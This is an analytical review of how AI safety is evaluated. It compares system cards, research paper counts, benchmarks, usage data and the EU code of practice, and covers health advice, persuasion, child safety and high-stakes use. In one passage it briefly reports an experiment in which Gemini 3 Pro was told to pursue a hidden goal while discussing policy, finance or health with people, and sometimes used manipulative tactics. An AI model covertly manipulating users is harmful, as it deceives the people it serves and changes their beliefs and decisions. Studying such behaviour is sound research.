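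The contrast may arise because outsiders can discover some problems more easily than others. Anyone can prompt a chatbot until it produces something offensive and post a screenshot, so the company gains by finding the fault first. Only the developer and its suppliers know how much energy went into training a model or what the people who labelled the data earned, so it is safer for the developer not to report either. Reuel and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the two extremes of their table, where sensitive content ranks first in both columns and labour conditions rank last.

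The evidence on politics is more limited. One company employee said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". The interviews took place in September and October 2025, just as the average for bias was recovering. The remark is good evidence that political pressure affected one company's priorities, but it does not show that politics caused the earlier decline across the industry. One of the university researchers blamed the decline on a lack of suitable tests.

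### Which models outsiders choose

Outsiders mostly test American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues think this is because those models are the most popular. Their data include 242 outside entries for Google's models, 216 for Alibaba's and 184 for Anthropic's, against 3 for the Israeli company AI21 Labs and 1 for G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The gap is smaller per release, with about 16 entries for Google, 22 for Alibaba and 20 for Anthropic, against 3 for AI21 Labs and 1 for G42.

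Popularity is a plausible explanation, though the researchers lacked reliable usage figures for closed models and chose their sample partly from lists that favour well-known ones. Other factors also matter. BigScience, an academic project, has 76 outside entries for three releases. That is about 25 per release, more than Google, whose models surely have many more users. BigScience's models are convenient to study because anyone can download and inspect them, and researchers have had years to do so.

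Access also limits which topics outsiders can cover. They produced nine entries on the environmental impact of open models from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and none on the impact of Anthropic's closed models. Even with an open model, outsiders can measure the energy used to run it but usually have to rely on the developer for the energy used to train it.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the amount of safety vocabulary in developers' model cards for models with downloadable weights depended more on who made the model than on how popular it was. Cards from Meta and Google had more of this vocabulary than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. A very popular model can therefore come with little safety information. Even frequent safety terms may not indicate testing, because many cards contain only general disclaimers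 about harmful content and describe no tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* reviewed 100 model cards and found that technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones were often present less than half the time.

If outsiders choose which models to test by popularity and developers keep to their usual reporting practices, a little-known model from a developer that reports little may get no public testing from either. This may not be a serious problem if few people use the model, but it is more worrying if the model is important in one country or one clinic despite being obscure internationally.

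### The gaps of 2023 and the system cards of 2026

An earlier review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), collected more than 200 safety evaluations published in English between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, included an evaluation only if somebody had applied it to a generative AI system. They found few tests of anything but text, few tests of several known risks, and few tests that covered the people using the model as well as the model itself.

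#### Images, sound and video

Only four of the evaluations concerned audio output, and none concerned video. Good voice and music generators already existed by then, but Rauh and colleagues suggest that research followed the rapid spread of chatbots. As a low-effort first step, they proposed transcribing speech and applying text tests to the transcript. However, a transcript loses sarcasm, and testers cannot tell from it that a system has imitated a real person's voice.

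Image and video generators now have some published safety information, but it is patchy. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documents of 14 widely used generators for information on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Among those with a public model or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and CSAM. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. The audit covered only documents, so these generators may still have safeguards.

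xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists requests for help with creating or distributing CSAM among its refusal tests for the language model. But the company's image generator, which could conceivably produce the material itself, had no card.

#### Mental health, children and medical advice

Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity. Even these were narrow, since 23% measured bias through the association of gender with occupation. Some of the best-known tests of this kind began as checks on whether a program could tell whom a pronoun refers to, and later researchers reused them as general measures of social bias. The least-tested risks were malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

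Developers have since added many tests of harm to vulnerable users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced two test sets in October 2025, one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and one for mental health. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI was testing both areas, as well as self-harm, in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. The company checks every reply because some problems emerge only after many turns. It also runs six tests for users under 18, covering sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

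The safeguards chapter of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, but none on mistakes in legal or financial advice. A developer may test legal and financial advice as an ability instead, but such a test measures the average quality of answers and may not show how badly the worst ones could hurt someone.

OpenAI runs this kind of ability test on medical advice. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, against 57.0 for the company's previous model, and 64.7 against 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians. OpenAI deducts points for length because longer answers have more chances to earn marks, which lowered Astra's score on the professional version from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between the best models are just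 noise, and recommends the professional version for measuring further progress. That makes sense for comparing models, but clinicians' questions are a poor substitute for questions from patients with no medical training.

These cards also contain unflattering results, so the prediction that companies will mostly publish good news is too strong for these companies, at least when a fault is modest and a remedy is available. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported somewhat more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than from its recent models. Anthropic largely dealt with the Fable 5 problems by changing the standing instructions on its own website, claude.ai. Other companies that build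 products on the model write their own instructions, so their users may not get that protection.

#### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation was once rarely tested but is now a standard risk category at several companies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added it to the severe risks it tracks, meaning models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. By November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation as one of four main risk domains, alongside weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Anthropic tests whether agents will run influence campaigns, and for Claude Opus 5 it introduced election-integrity tests that run over several turns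 of conversation.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has chapters on model safety, robustness, health, factual errors and alignment, but none has a section devoted to persuasion. The other companies' persuasion tests lean towards deliberate, large-scale misuse, such as propaganda campaigns. A model could pass an election test and still gradually talk one lonely user into a bad investment.

There has been the least progress on socioeconomic and environmental harm, judging by the figures on emissions and labour. Unlike manipulation or self-harm, these effects do not appear in a model's answers, so developers cannot detect them with automated tests of outputs.

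#### People and their circumstances

Most of the evaluations in the 2023 review examined a model's output in isolation. Rauh and colleagues point out that outsiders can do this most easily, because companies sell access to their models but keep their training data and filters private. Studies of what happens to users over months need other methods, such as interviews and long-term surveys.

Simulated conversations narrow this gap a little because the user at least reacts to what the model writes, but that user is still a program. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) object that safety tests for mental health mostly use small simulated sets, and that nobody knows how closely these resemble real people's writing. They used 20,000 real conversations instead. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, a company in this field, so they have unusually good data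 but also a commercial interest in the comparison.

OpenAI also builds many of its tests from real conversations, but it selects cases that its earlier models handled badly, so the tests are good at detecting improvement but, as OpenAI warns, their error rates do not represent ordinary use. Suppose a model fails 10% of these hard cases on self-harm. If one conversation in a thousand is that hard, the failures affect one conversation in ten thousand, but if one in a million is, they affect one in ten million. To estimate expected harm, an outsider would also need to know how common the hard cases are.

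## Research papers: what companies and universities study

Research papers show more of what a company's staff choose to study than system cards do, and they allow a comparison with academics, who don't sell chatbots. Strauss and colleagues compared papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and found that high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These figures are fairly good evidence that both groups neglect these areas, but weak evidence that companies neglect them more.

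### Counting by author and keyword

The count covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly from the open database OpenAlex. They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", then had an OpenAI language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

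Many of these papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers used fractional authorship, which credits each institution with its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. By this method, the 1,178 safety papers count as 693, and the whole collection counts as 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

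The figures for high-stakes areas come from a separate keyword search of the whole collection, not just the safety papers. The search found 217 university papers (6%) and 67 company papers (4%). The table below shows the main rows, with each group's share of its own papers in brackets.

| Area | Examples of search words | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
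| Misinformation | misinformation, disinformation, phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Behaviour | persuasion, sycophancy, addictive | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors, factual errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. None of the behaviour papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. In their own search of the leading AI conferences, Chalkidis and Søgaard found only two papers on addiction in 2025 and none on the loss of skills.

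### How far the percentages can be trusted

Only 26 more company papers over five years would have raised the companies' share from 4% to the universities' 6%. Companies devoted a smaller share of their papers than universities did to medicine and misinformation, about the same share to behaviour, and twice the share to accuracy. Google DeepMind published 63% of the company papers, so the company figure mostly describes one firm.

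The choice of denominator matters more. Most of the 5,105 papers are ordinary research on building and using models, and so are many of the keyword matches. Only 26% of the medical matches and 18% of the finance matches also count as safety and reliability research. The high-stakes areas make up about 16% of the 693 safety and reliability papers. That looks much less like neglect, although it is spread over eight areas, and medicine's part is only about 2%.

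The keywords probably miss a lot. A paper about patients and doctors that never uses "hospital" or "clinician" would not count as medical. Strauss and colleagues did not search for legal advice at all, and they left out system cards, where developers report many of their tests on self-harm and persuasion. The number of university papers on medicine is also 57 in the text but 53 in the table. This hardly affects the result, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between rows.

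Counting papers also hides their influence. The nine company papers on medicine had 1,239 citations between them, while the 53 university papers had 880.

### From deployed products to unreleased models

Strauss and colleagues argue that company research has shifted from products in use to models before release. OpenAI's early papers, for example, discussed the misuse and social effects of models it had released. Papers on testing and on alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) have multiplied, while companies have largely left ethics and bias to academics.

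Even research on testing mostly covers systems before release. The researchers had two language models sort the testing papers, and only about 15–35% dealt substantively with deployed systems, through data from real use, studies of users or live monitoring. The range is wide because both models left many papers unclassified. Only four papers in the whole collection addressed moderation and filtering, the parts of a product meant to catch a model's bad answers.

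The companies published little on post-deployment risks throughout the period. The main change is that research on unreleased models grew, so "shift" is a slightly misleading word. The decline in research on bias is a clearer case of companies dropping a subject.

Some of the missing research may exist but be unpublished. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding research back to keep its competitive edge.

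### Safety research at the main conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a later study of different papers using a different method, also found little research on people or products. It examined whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI and AI ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety narrowly, as work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The ethics category covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

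They found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. Three subfields account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, which studies how models work internally (761 papers); red-teaming (422); and alignment training (398). The next table shows the kinds of methods and evidence the two fields use.

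| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 24 safety papers studied people, 17 used evidence from deployed systems, and 9 audited a deployed system. Ethics researchers did all three far more often, but only about one in twenty of their papers used evidence from deployed systems.

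Safety researchers changed their focus in response to the arrival of chatbots. In 2020, more than half of their papers were about understanding models, and by 2025 about 60% were about attacking, constraining or testing them. But the share that mentioned any harm to people or social groups stayed near 11%.

Eight of the safety papers mention race and none names Black communities, partly because the definitions put most research on social bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro separately coded the wording of the abstracts, which is a better test. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The other 251 include studies which found that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. If safety researchers don't see this as their subject, they may test whether a filter blocks abuse but not whether it also blocks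 some groups' ordinary speech.

Silva and Oduro's narrow definition of safety limits what their study can show about high-stakes uses. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, had classified many of the same papers under a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. A paper on whether a chatbot gives correct drug doses would probably fall under reliability and be left out of the analysis. The study also leaves out workshops, preprints, industry reports and the conferences' special tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

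The labels seem reasonably good. A second language model's labels closely matched the first's on subject matter and references to race. They matched less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper in the study (a kappa of 0.46), although a human reviewer agreed with the first model's label in 29 of 34 disagreements. The labels for methods and evidence had no such check, so the 0.8% and 0.4% could be quite inaccurate, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for such research to be common.

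### Profit and concern with existential risk

Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of products in use on commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They argue for these explanations but don't test them.

University papers showed a similar pattern to company papers, with 94% falling outside the high-stakes areas. Academics have no sales to protect, so profit probably isn't the main cause. Causes that affect both groups, such as the cost of studying people, would explain the pattern better. Academics also lack the usage data that companies keep private.

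Companies could still influence universities indirectly. Company papers average 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the proportion of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, even as the field engages with them more. The attention to industry papers fits the idea that academics follow industry's lead, but researchers also cite papers that introduced a model or method they need.

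The conference data are evidence against a simple version of the second explanation. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on the subjects closest to catastrophe: biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by models, and methods for controlling models that may not be trustworthy. But Strauss and colleagues make the subtler claim that people who hold this philosophy see the model itself as the source of danger. That view could well encourage work on interpretability and alignment training, which together make up 53% of the safety papers. However, alignment training also makes a chatbot more pleasant and useful, so a company that cared only about sales would fund it too. We can't distinguish the two motives by counting papers. Comparing each company's topics before and after it began selling a chatbot would be a better start.

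### Company studies since March 2025

Companies have since published several large studies of health, emotional reliance and persuasion. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI and Penda Health, which owns the clinics, ran the study themselves.

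Google's much smaller trial, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), had 100 patients in Boston describe their symptoms to a chatbot before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. The chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. The trial excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and anyone who had only a phone. These exclusions make sense in a first trial, but they leave the chatbot untested on many of the people for whom testing is most needed.

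OpenAI also monitors health conversations in ChatGPT itself. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask about health and wellness each week, and that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The company does not give the starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how likely an answer is to contain an error.

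Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied emotional reliance in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They analysed over 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and ran a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 people. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, so an average over all users would hide this group.

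For Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's own model, for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average, so training a model on such ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

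*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on persuasion with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to pursue a hidden goal. Results differed by topic and country. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how often it changed people's minds or behaviour. An automated test that counts such tactics is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment with people.

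These studies weaken the claim that companies won't publish research on deployed products, although the manipulation experiments took place in an artificial setting and none of the studies tests legal advice. They would also add very little to a repeat of the count by Strauss and colleagues. OpenAI employs 7 of the Nairobi study's 18 authors, so that study would add 0.39 of a company paper. The abstract of OpenAI's study of emotional well-being contains none of the search words. The manipulation study would count under finance but not under behaviour.

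The counts can also miss tests by outside researchers. In February 2026, less than seven weeks after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York medical school, published a test of it. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns of Safety Risks* reports that the product underestimated the urgency of 52% of the simulated emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* cautions that the test captured a single point in time. Neither count would have included the study, because Mount Sinai is not one of the six universities and the study appeared in Nature Medicine, not at an AI conference. Medical journals may contain much more of the testing that seems to be missing.

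## Benchmarks compared with real work and everyday use

A keyword search can identify papers about evaluation, but not the tasks that models are tested on. Several research teams have therefore sorted benchmark tasks by subject and compared them with the jobs people do, the help they ask chatbots for, or the risks listed in European rules. All of the teams found large gaps, though the gaps differed from one comparison to another.

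### Agent benchmarks and American jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, such as repairing a program, planning a trip or finding a product in an online shop.

The researchers matched tasks with jobs using O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. They gave GPT-5 the text of a benchmark task and asked it to pick every matching entry from a list of occupations and their tasks, grouped into 23 fields such as management and legal work. They did the same with a list of 41 general activities, which they call skills, such as getting information.

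The study sampled the larger benchmarks until further tasks added little new information, and ended up with 10,288 tasks. Most large benchmarks contributed 300 tasks each, so WebShop, with 12,251 shopping tasks, counts no more than SWE-bench, with 2,294 programming tasks.

According to the main text, two annotators checked a sample of 90 tasks and agreed with GPT-5's choices 90.9% of the time on fields and 89.3% on skills. According to the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed 92% and 93% of the time. In both accounts, the annotators judged answers GPT-5 had already given, which usually produces higher agreement than labelling from scratch. Even so, an error rate of around 10% could not create differences as large as those the researchers found.

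Computing and mathematics dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6% of employment. Of the 19,179 mapped examples, 1.4% are in management, 0.7% in architecture and engineering, and 0.3% in legal work. (The examples outnumber the sampled tasks, apparently because one task can count in several fields.) An agent could attempt much of the work in these three fields because it is done on computers. Wang and colleagues class 88% of management work, 71% of architecture and engineering work, and 70% of legal work as digital.

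Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, puts management at 7% of US employment. Its coverage ratio is therefore:

1.4% ÷ 7% = 0.2

Management has about 270 of the mapped examples, a fifth of the roughly 1,340 it would have if the examples were distributed in proportion to employment.

The ratio is approximate because its two figures come from different studies, which disagree about employment. Anthropic puts computing and mathematics at 4% of employment, while Wang and colleagues put it at 7.6%. They may have weighted jobs by how much of the work is digital, which would raise the share of office occupations. If that also nearly doubled management's share, management's ratio would be about 0.1. Management tasks make up 4% of Claude sessions, so the ratio is 0.35 when measured against usage instead of employment.

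Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks that ask a single question and mark the answer, which they say already cover simple tasks well in many of the neglected fields. The 0.3% for legal work therefore means that few tests have an agent carry out legal work over many steps. We can infer little from it about how often researchers test a chatbot's answer to a tenant facing eviction.

Programming tests may also be useful beyond software, since an agent that can program can automate work in other fields. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that general programming tests miss the details of each field. They attribute the imbalance mostly to how easy programming tasks are to specify and check.

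The results for skills may matter more for high-stakes uses. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They do very little to test interaction with other people. A nurse or a debt adviser often has to find out what a client has not mentioned, which a benchmark cannot test if it supplies all the facts at the start.

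### What people ask chatbots for

Employment statistics leave out many of the uses of AI that could do the most damage. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot about her own medication is not doing paid work, so a list of occupations does not cover her question, though chat logs do.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The most common uses are practical guidance, writing and searching for information, which made up 28.3%, 28.1% and 21.3% of messages in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the company's large usage study of September 2025. Images, sound and video have since grown to 7.8%. These categories mix trivial and serious questions, since practical guidance can mean a workout plan or advice on chest pain.

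Health has the best usage figures of any high-stakes subject. OpenAI estimated in January that health care accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages and that 40 million people asked about it every day (Medical Economics, *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions*, 2026). The company later put the number at more than 230 million people a week. Not all of these questions are medical. EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* reports 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including prices, claims and bills.

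Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. This is weak evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because they cannot see a doctor. A clinic open nine to five on weekdays is closed for 76% of the week, so most questions asked at random times would fall outside its hours.

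The most detailed figures on personal advice come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of these. The table converts the figures for the four largest topics into shares of all conversations.

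| Topic | Share of guidance conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 1.6% |
| Career | 26% | 1.5% |
| Relationships | 12% | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 0.6% |

Legal questions had their own category but were not among the top four, so they must make up less than 0.7% of all conversations. By this measure, each of these subjects accounts for a small share of use.

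Anthropic's 1.6% for health is not comparable with OpenAI's 5%, because Anthropic excluded requests for objective information. It would count "Should I stop taking this drug?" but probably not "What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen?", although a wrong answer to either could hurt someone.

The prevalence of emotional support is even harder to measure. *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think* (Iyer, 2025) reported an earlier Anthropic finding that emotional support and personal advice made up 2.9% of Claude conversations, and companionship and roleplay less than 0.5%. The newer 6% figure uses a different definition, so it does not show that such use has doubled. Neither figure is much evidence about apps designed for companionship, whose users presumably chose them for that purpose.

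The timing of a sample also affects the result. Anthropic's June report found that conversations shift at weekends towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample of a few ordinary weekdays would understate all of these uses.

### Which conversations have high stakes

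*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a Stanford study, sorted 249,834 Claude conversations by the consequences of the task. Of those with a task to classify, 44% were "consequential", meaning the work affected outsiders, was hard to undo or carried a high internal cost. Another 12% were "high stakes", meaning the work was irreversible or had a major public, financial or legal impact.

Legal and financial guidance ranked highest. About 24% of its conversations were high-stakes, and it averaged 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 3. Software development averaged 1.37. Yet legal work makes up only 0.3% of the agent examples that Wang and colleagues mapped.

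Personal health and lifestyle guidance averaged 1.19, below creative writing at 1.25. The low score probably reflects the definitions more than the danger, because they mention public, financial and legal consequences but not injury, and the category mixes lifestyle questions with medical ones. An average also hides rare serious cases. If one health conversation in a hundred concerned a dangerous dose and the rest were about exercise, the category would still get a low score.

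### How companies classify private conversations

Almost nobody reads the conversations behind these figures. Each month, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages from adults with individual accounts, removes personal details, and has language models label each message. It then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can trace the published figures back to a particular message.

OpenAI's topic labels limit what outsiders can learn from the data. The first version used 24 topics. One combined health with fitness, beauty and self-care, and another covered relationships and personal reflection. None covered legal or financial help. The classifier might put a question about an eviction notice under specific information, how-to advice or, if the user wanted a letter to the landlord, writing. OpenAI merged the 24 topics into seven before publication, so even health no longer has its own label and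 falls under "practical guidance".

Anthropic's tool instead has Claude answer a researcher's question, such as what type of guidance a person wants, for every conversation. The tool groups the answers into categories and shows the researcher only the categories and their percentages. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, including the Stanford laboratory that studied stakes, use the tool for their own studies (Anthropic, 2026). The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, which reviewed their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that could help people misuse its products.

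A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and the mistake is hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. But people in WildChat use AI more casually than Claude users do, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

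OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations. A person who writes forty messages about a divorce counts forty times in OpenAI's data but may count only once in Anthropic's. A subject that people discuss at length will therefore look more important in OpenAI's data, even if the same number of people raise it.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the programming product Codex, so the company warns that it probably understates business and technical use. A bank that uses a model to assess loans, or a hospital that uses one to summarise records, would not appear in the data, and the people affected may not know that AI was involved. Figures for ChatGPT and Claude are also a poor guide to rival products, whose users may differ. Computing and mathematics accounts for roughly 30% of Claude use, so anyone who relied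 on Claude's figures alone would probably overestimate how much the public uses AI for programming.

### Benchmarks built around use and workers' wishes

*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) was an early attempt to compare benchmarks with everyday use. Miller and Tang used a survey of Danish workers to sort the tasks that AI could speed up most into six abilities: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, organising data, generating text and finding information. They then checked this list against the 100 most common tasks in a large set of Claude conversations. Those tasks made up just over half of all use in the set.

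For comparison, the researchers collected 19 benchmarks that leading developers report when releasing models. They judged each by how closely it resembled real requests, how broad its content was, whether it had a clear standard of accuracy, and whether it measured clarity and the time a user saves. They found suitable benchmarks for only four of the six abilities.

This comparison shows less about neglected high-stakes uses than the title suggests. "Finding information" could mean looking up a recipe or a drug interaction, so a good benchmark for that ability may not test the dangerous cases. The Claude data also described every conversation as an occupational task, which is a poor fit for personal problems. Still, the list of 19 includes several tests of programming and mathematics but none devoted to health, law or personal finance.

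*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. Its 130 tasks cover 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 and high total wages, and are based on the duties that workers most wanted to hand over.

How a benchmark's tasks are chosen changes what the test contains. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark selects work for its economic value, and for reporters it has a model edit a story from a prepared packet of sources. Reporters said they most wanted help with checking facts, so in JobBench the model gets several years of water-quality records and official guidance, and must find where pollution exceeded the limits and which communities were at risk.

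GPT-5.4 matched or beat human experts on 83% of GDPval tasks but scored 38.9% on the harder half of JobBench. The benchmarks are scored differently, so the gap does not measure how much harder JobBench's tasks are. The best system on JobBench scored 45.9% when Li and colleagues published in May 2026, and newer models have come out since.

Li and colleagues also measured how much researchers and start-ups worked on each of the 35 occupations. Papers on AI agents focused heavily on the work of computer scientists, while start-ups focused more on customer service and financial management. This fits the idea that researchers and companies neglect different things. Both groups did slightly more work on occupations in which models scored badly, but the correlation for papers (−0.15) could easily be due to chance in a sample of 35 occupations.

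Workers' preferences are a sensible guide to making useful products but a poor way to find dangers. A pharmacist may not want AI to advise patients on doses, so a benchmark built on her preferences would omit that duty, even though her customers, whom the survey did not cover, may be asking a chatbot anyway. Li and colleagues also dropped duties they could not turn into digital tasks with a clear marking method, which brings back some of the bias towards checkable work. They warn against using JobBench to decide whether AI can work without supervision in medicine, law, finance or other high-stakes settings.

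Their paper does mention PRBench, a more direct test of two neglected subjects, which uses criteria written by experts to grade legal and financial reasoning. PRBench is not among the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues counted, so the shortage of legal tests for agents does not mean that law has no tests.

### Popular benchmarks and the EU's list

A third yardstick is regulators' list of risks. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act sets out what developers of the most powerful models should consider when they assess severe risks to society. It lists 13 capabilities, such as hacking and evading human oversight, and nine propensities (tendencies in a model's behaviour), such as discriminatory bias.

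*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover this list. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identify which capabilities and propensities each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks tested. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 597 of the questions (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities).

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact), and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. Prandi and colleagues' counts show that these are shares of all questions, although the paper describes them as shares of the relevant questions. One question can test several things, so the percentages for the whole list add up to more than 100%.

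Few questions were about dangerous capabilities. There were 31 about hacking, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and none about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

These zeros apply only to the six benchmarks in the study. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers commonly report, plus one newer exam, and left out tests of coding and mathematics. Their survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the six did not include these. System cards describe many dedicated tests of hacking and other dangerous abilities, often by outside specialists. The study shows that a high score on popular benchmarks is no evidence of safety in these areas, but it does not show a general lack of tests.

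The large figure for hallucination is also less reassuring than it looks, because most of these questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where any wrong answer can count as a hallucination. Choosing the wrong option in a chemistry exam is different from inventing a court case. Prandi and colleagues point out that such questions do not test hallucination in long conversations or in medical and legal advice.

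One result suggests that the labels are less accurate than the overall agreement implies. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, as testing a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", and exactly the same number as testing hallucination. It seems unlikely that three-quarters of an academic exam tests whether a model will act harmfully. Without this exam, the average for hallucination falls only to 59%, but the average for unreliability falls from 31% to 23%.

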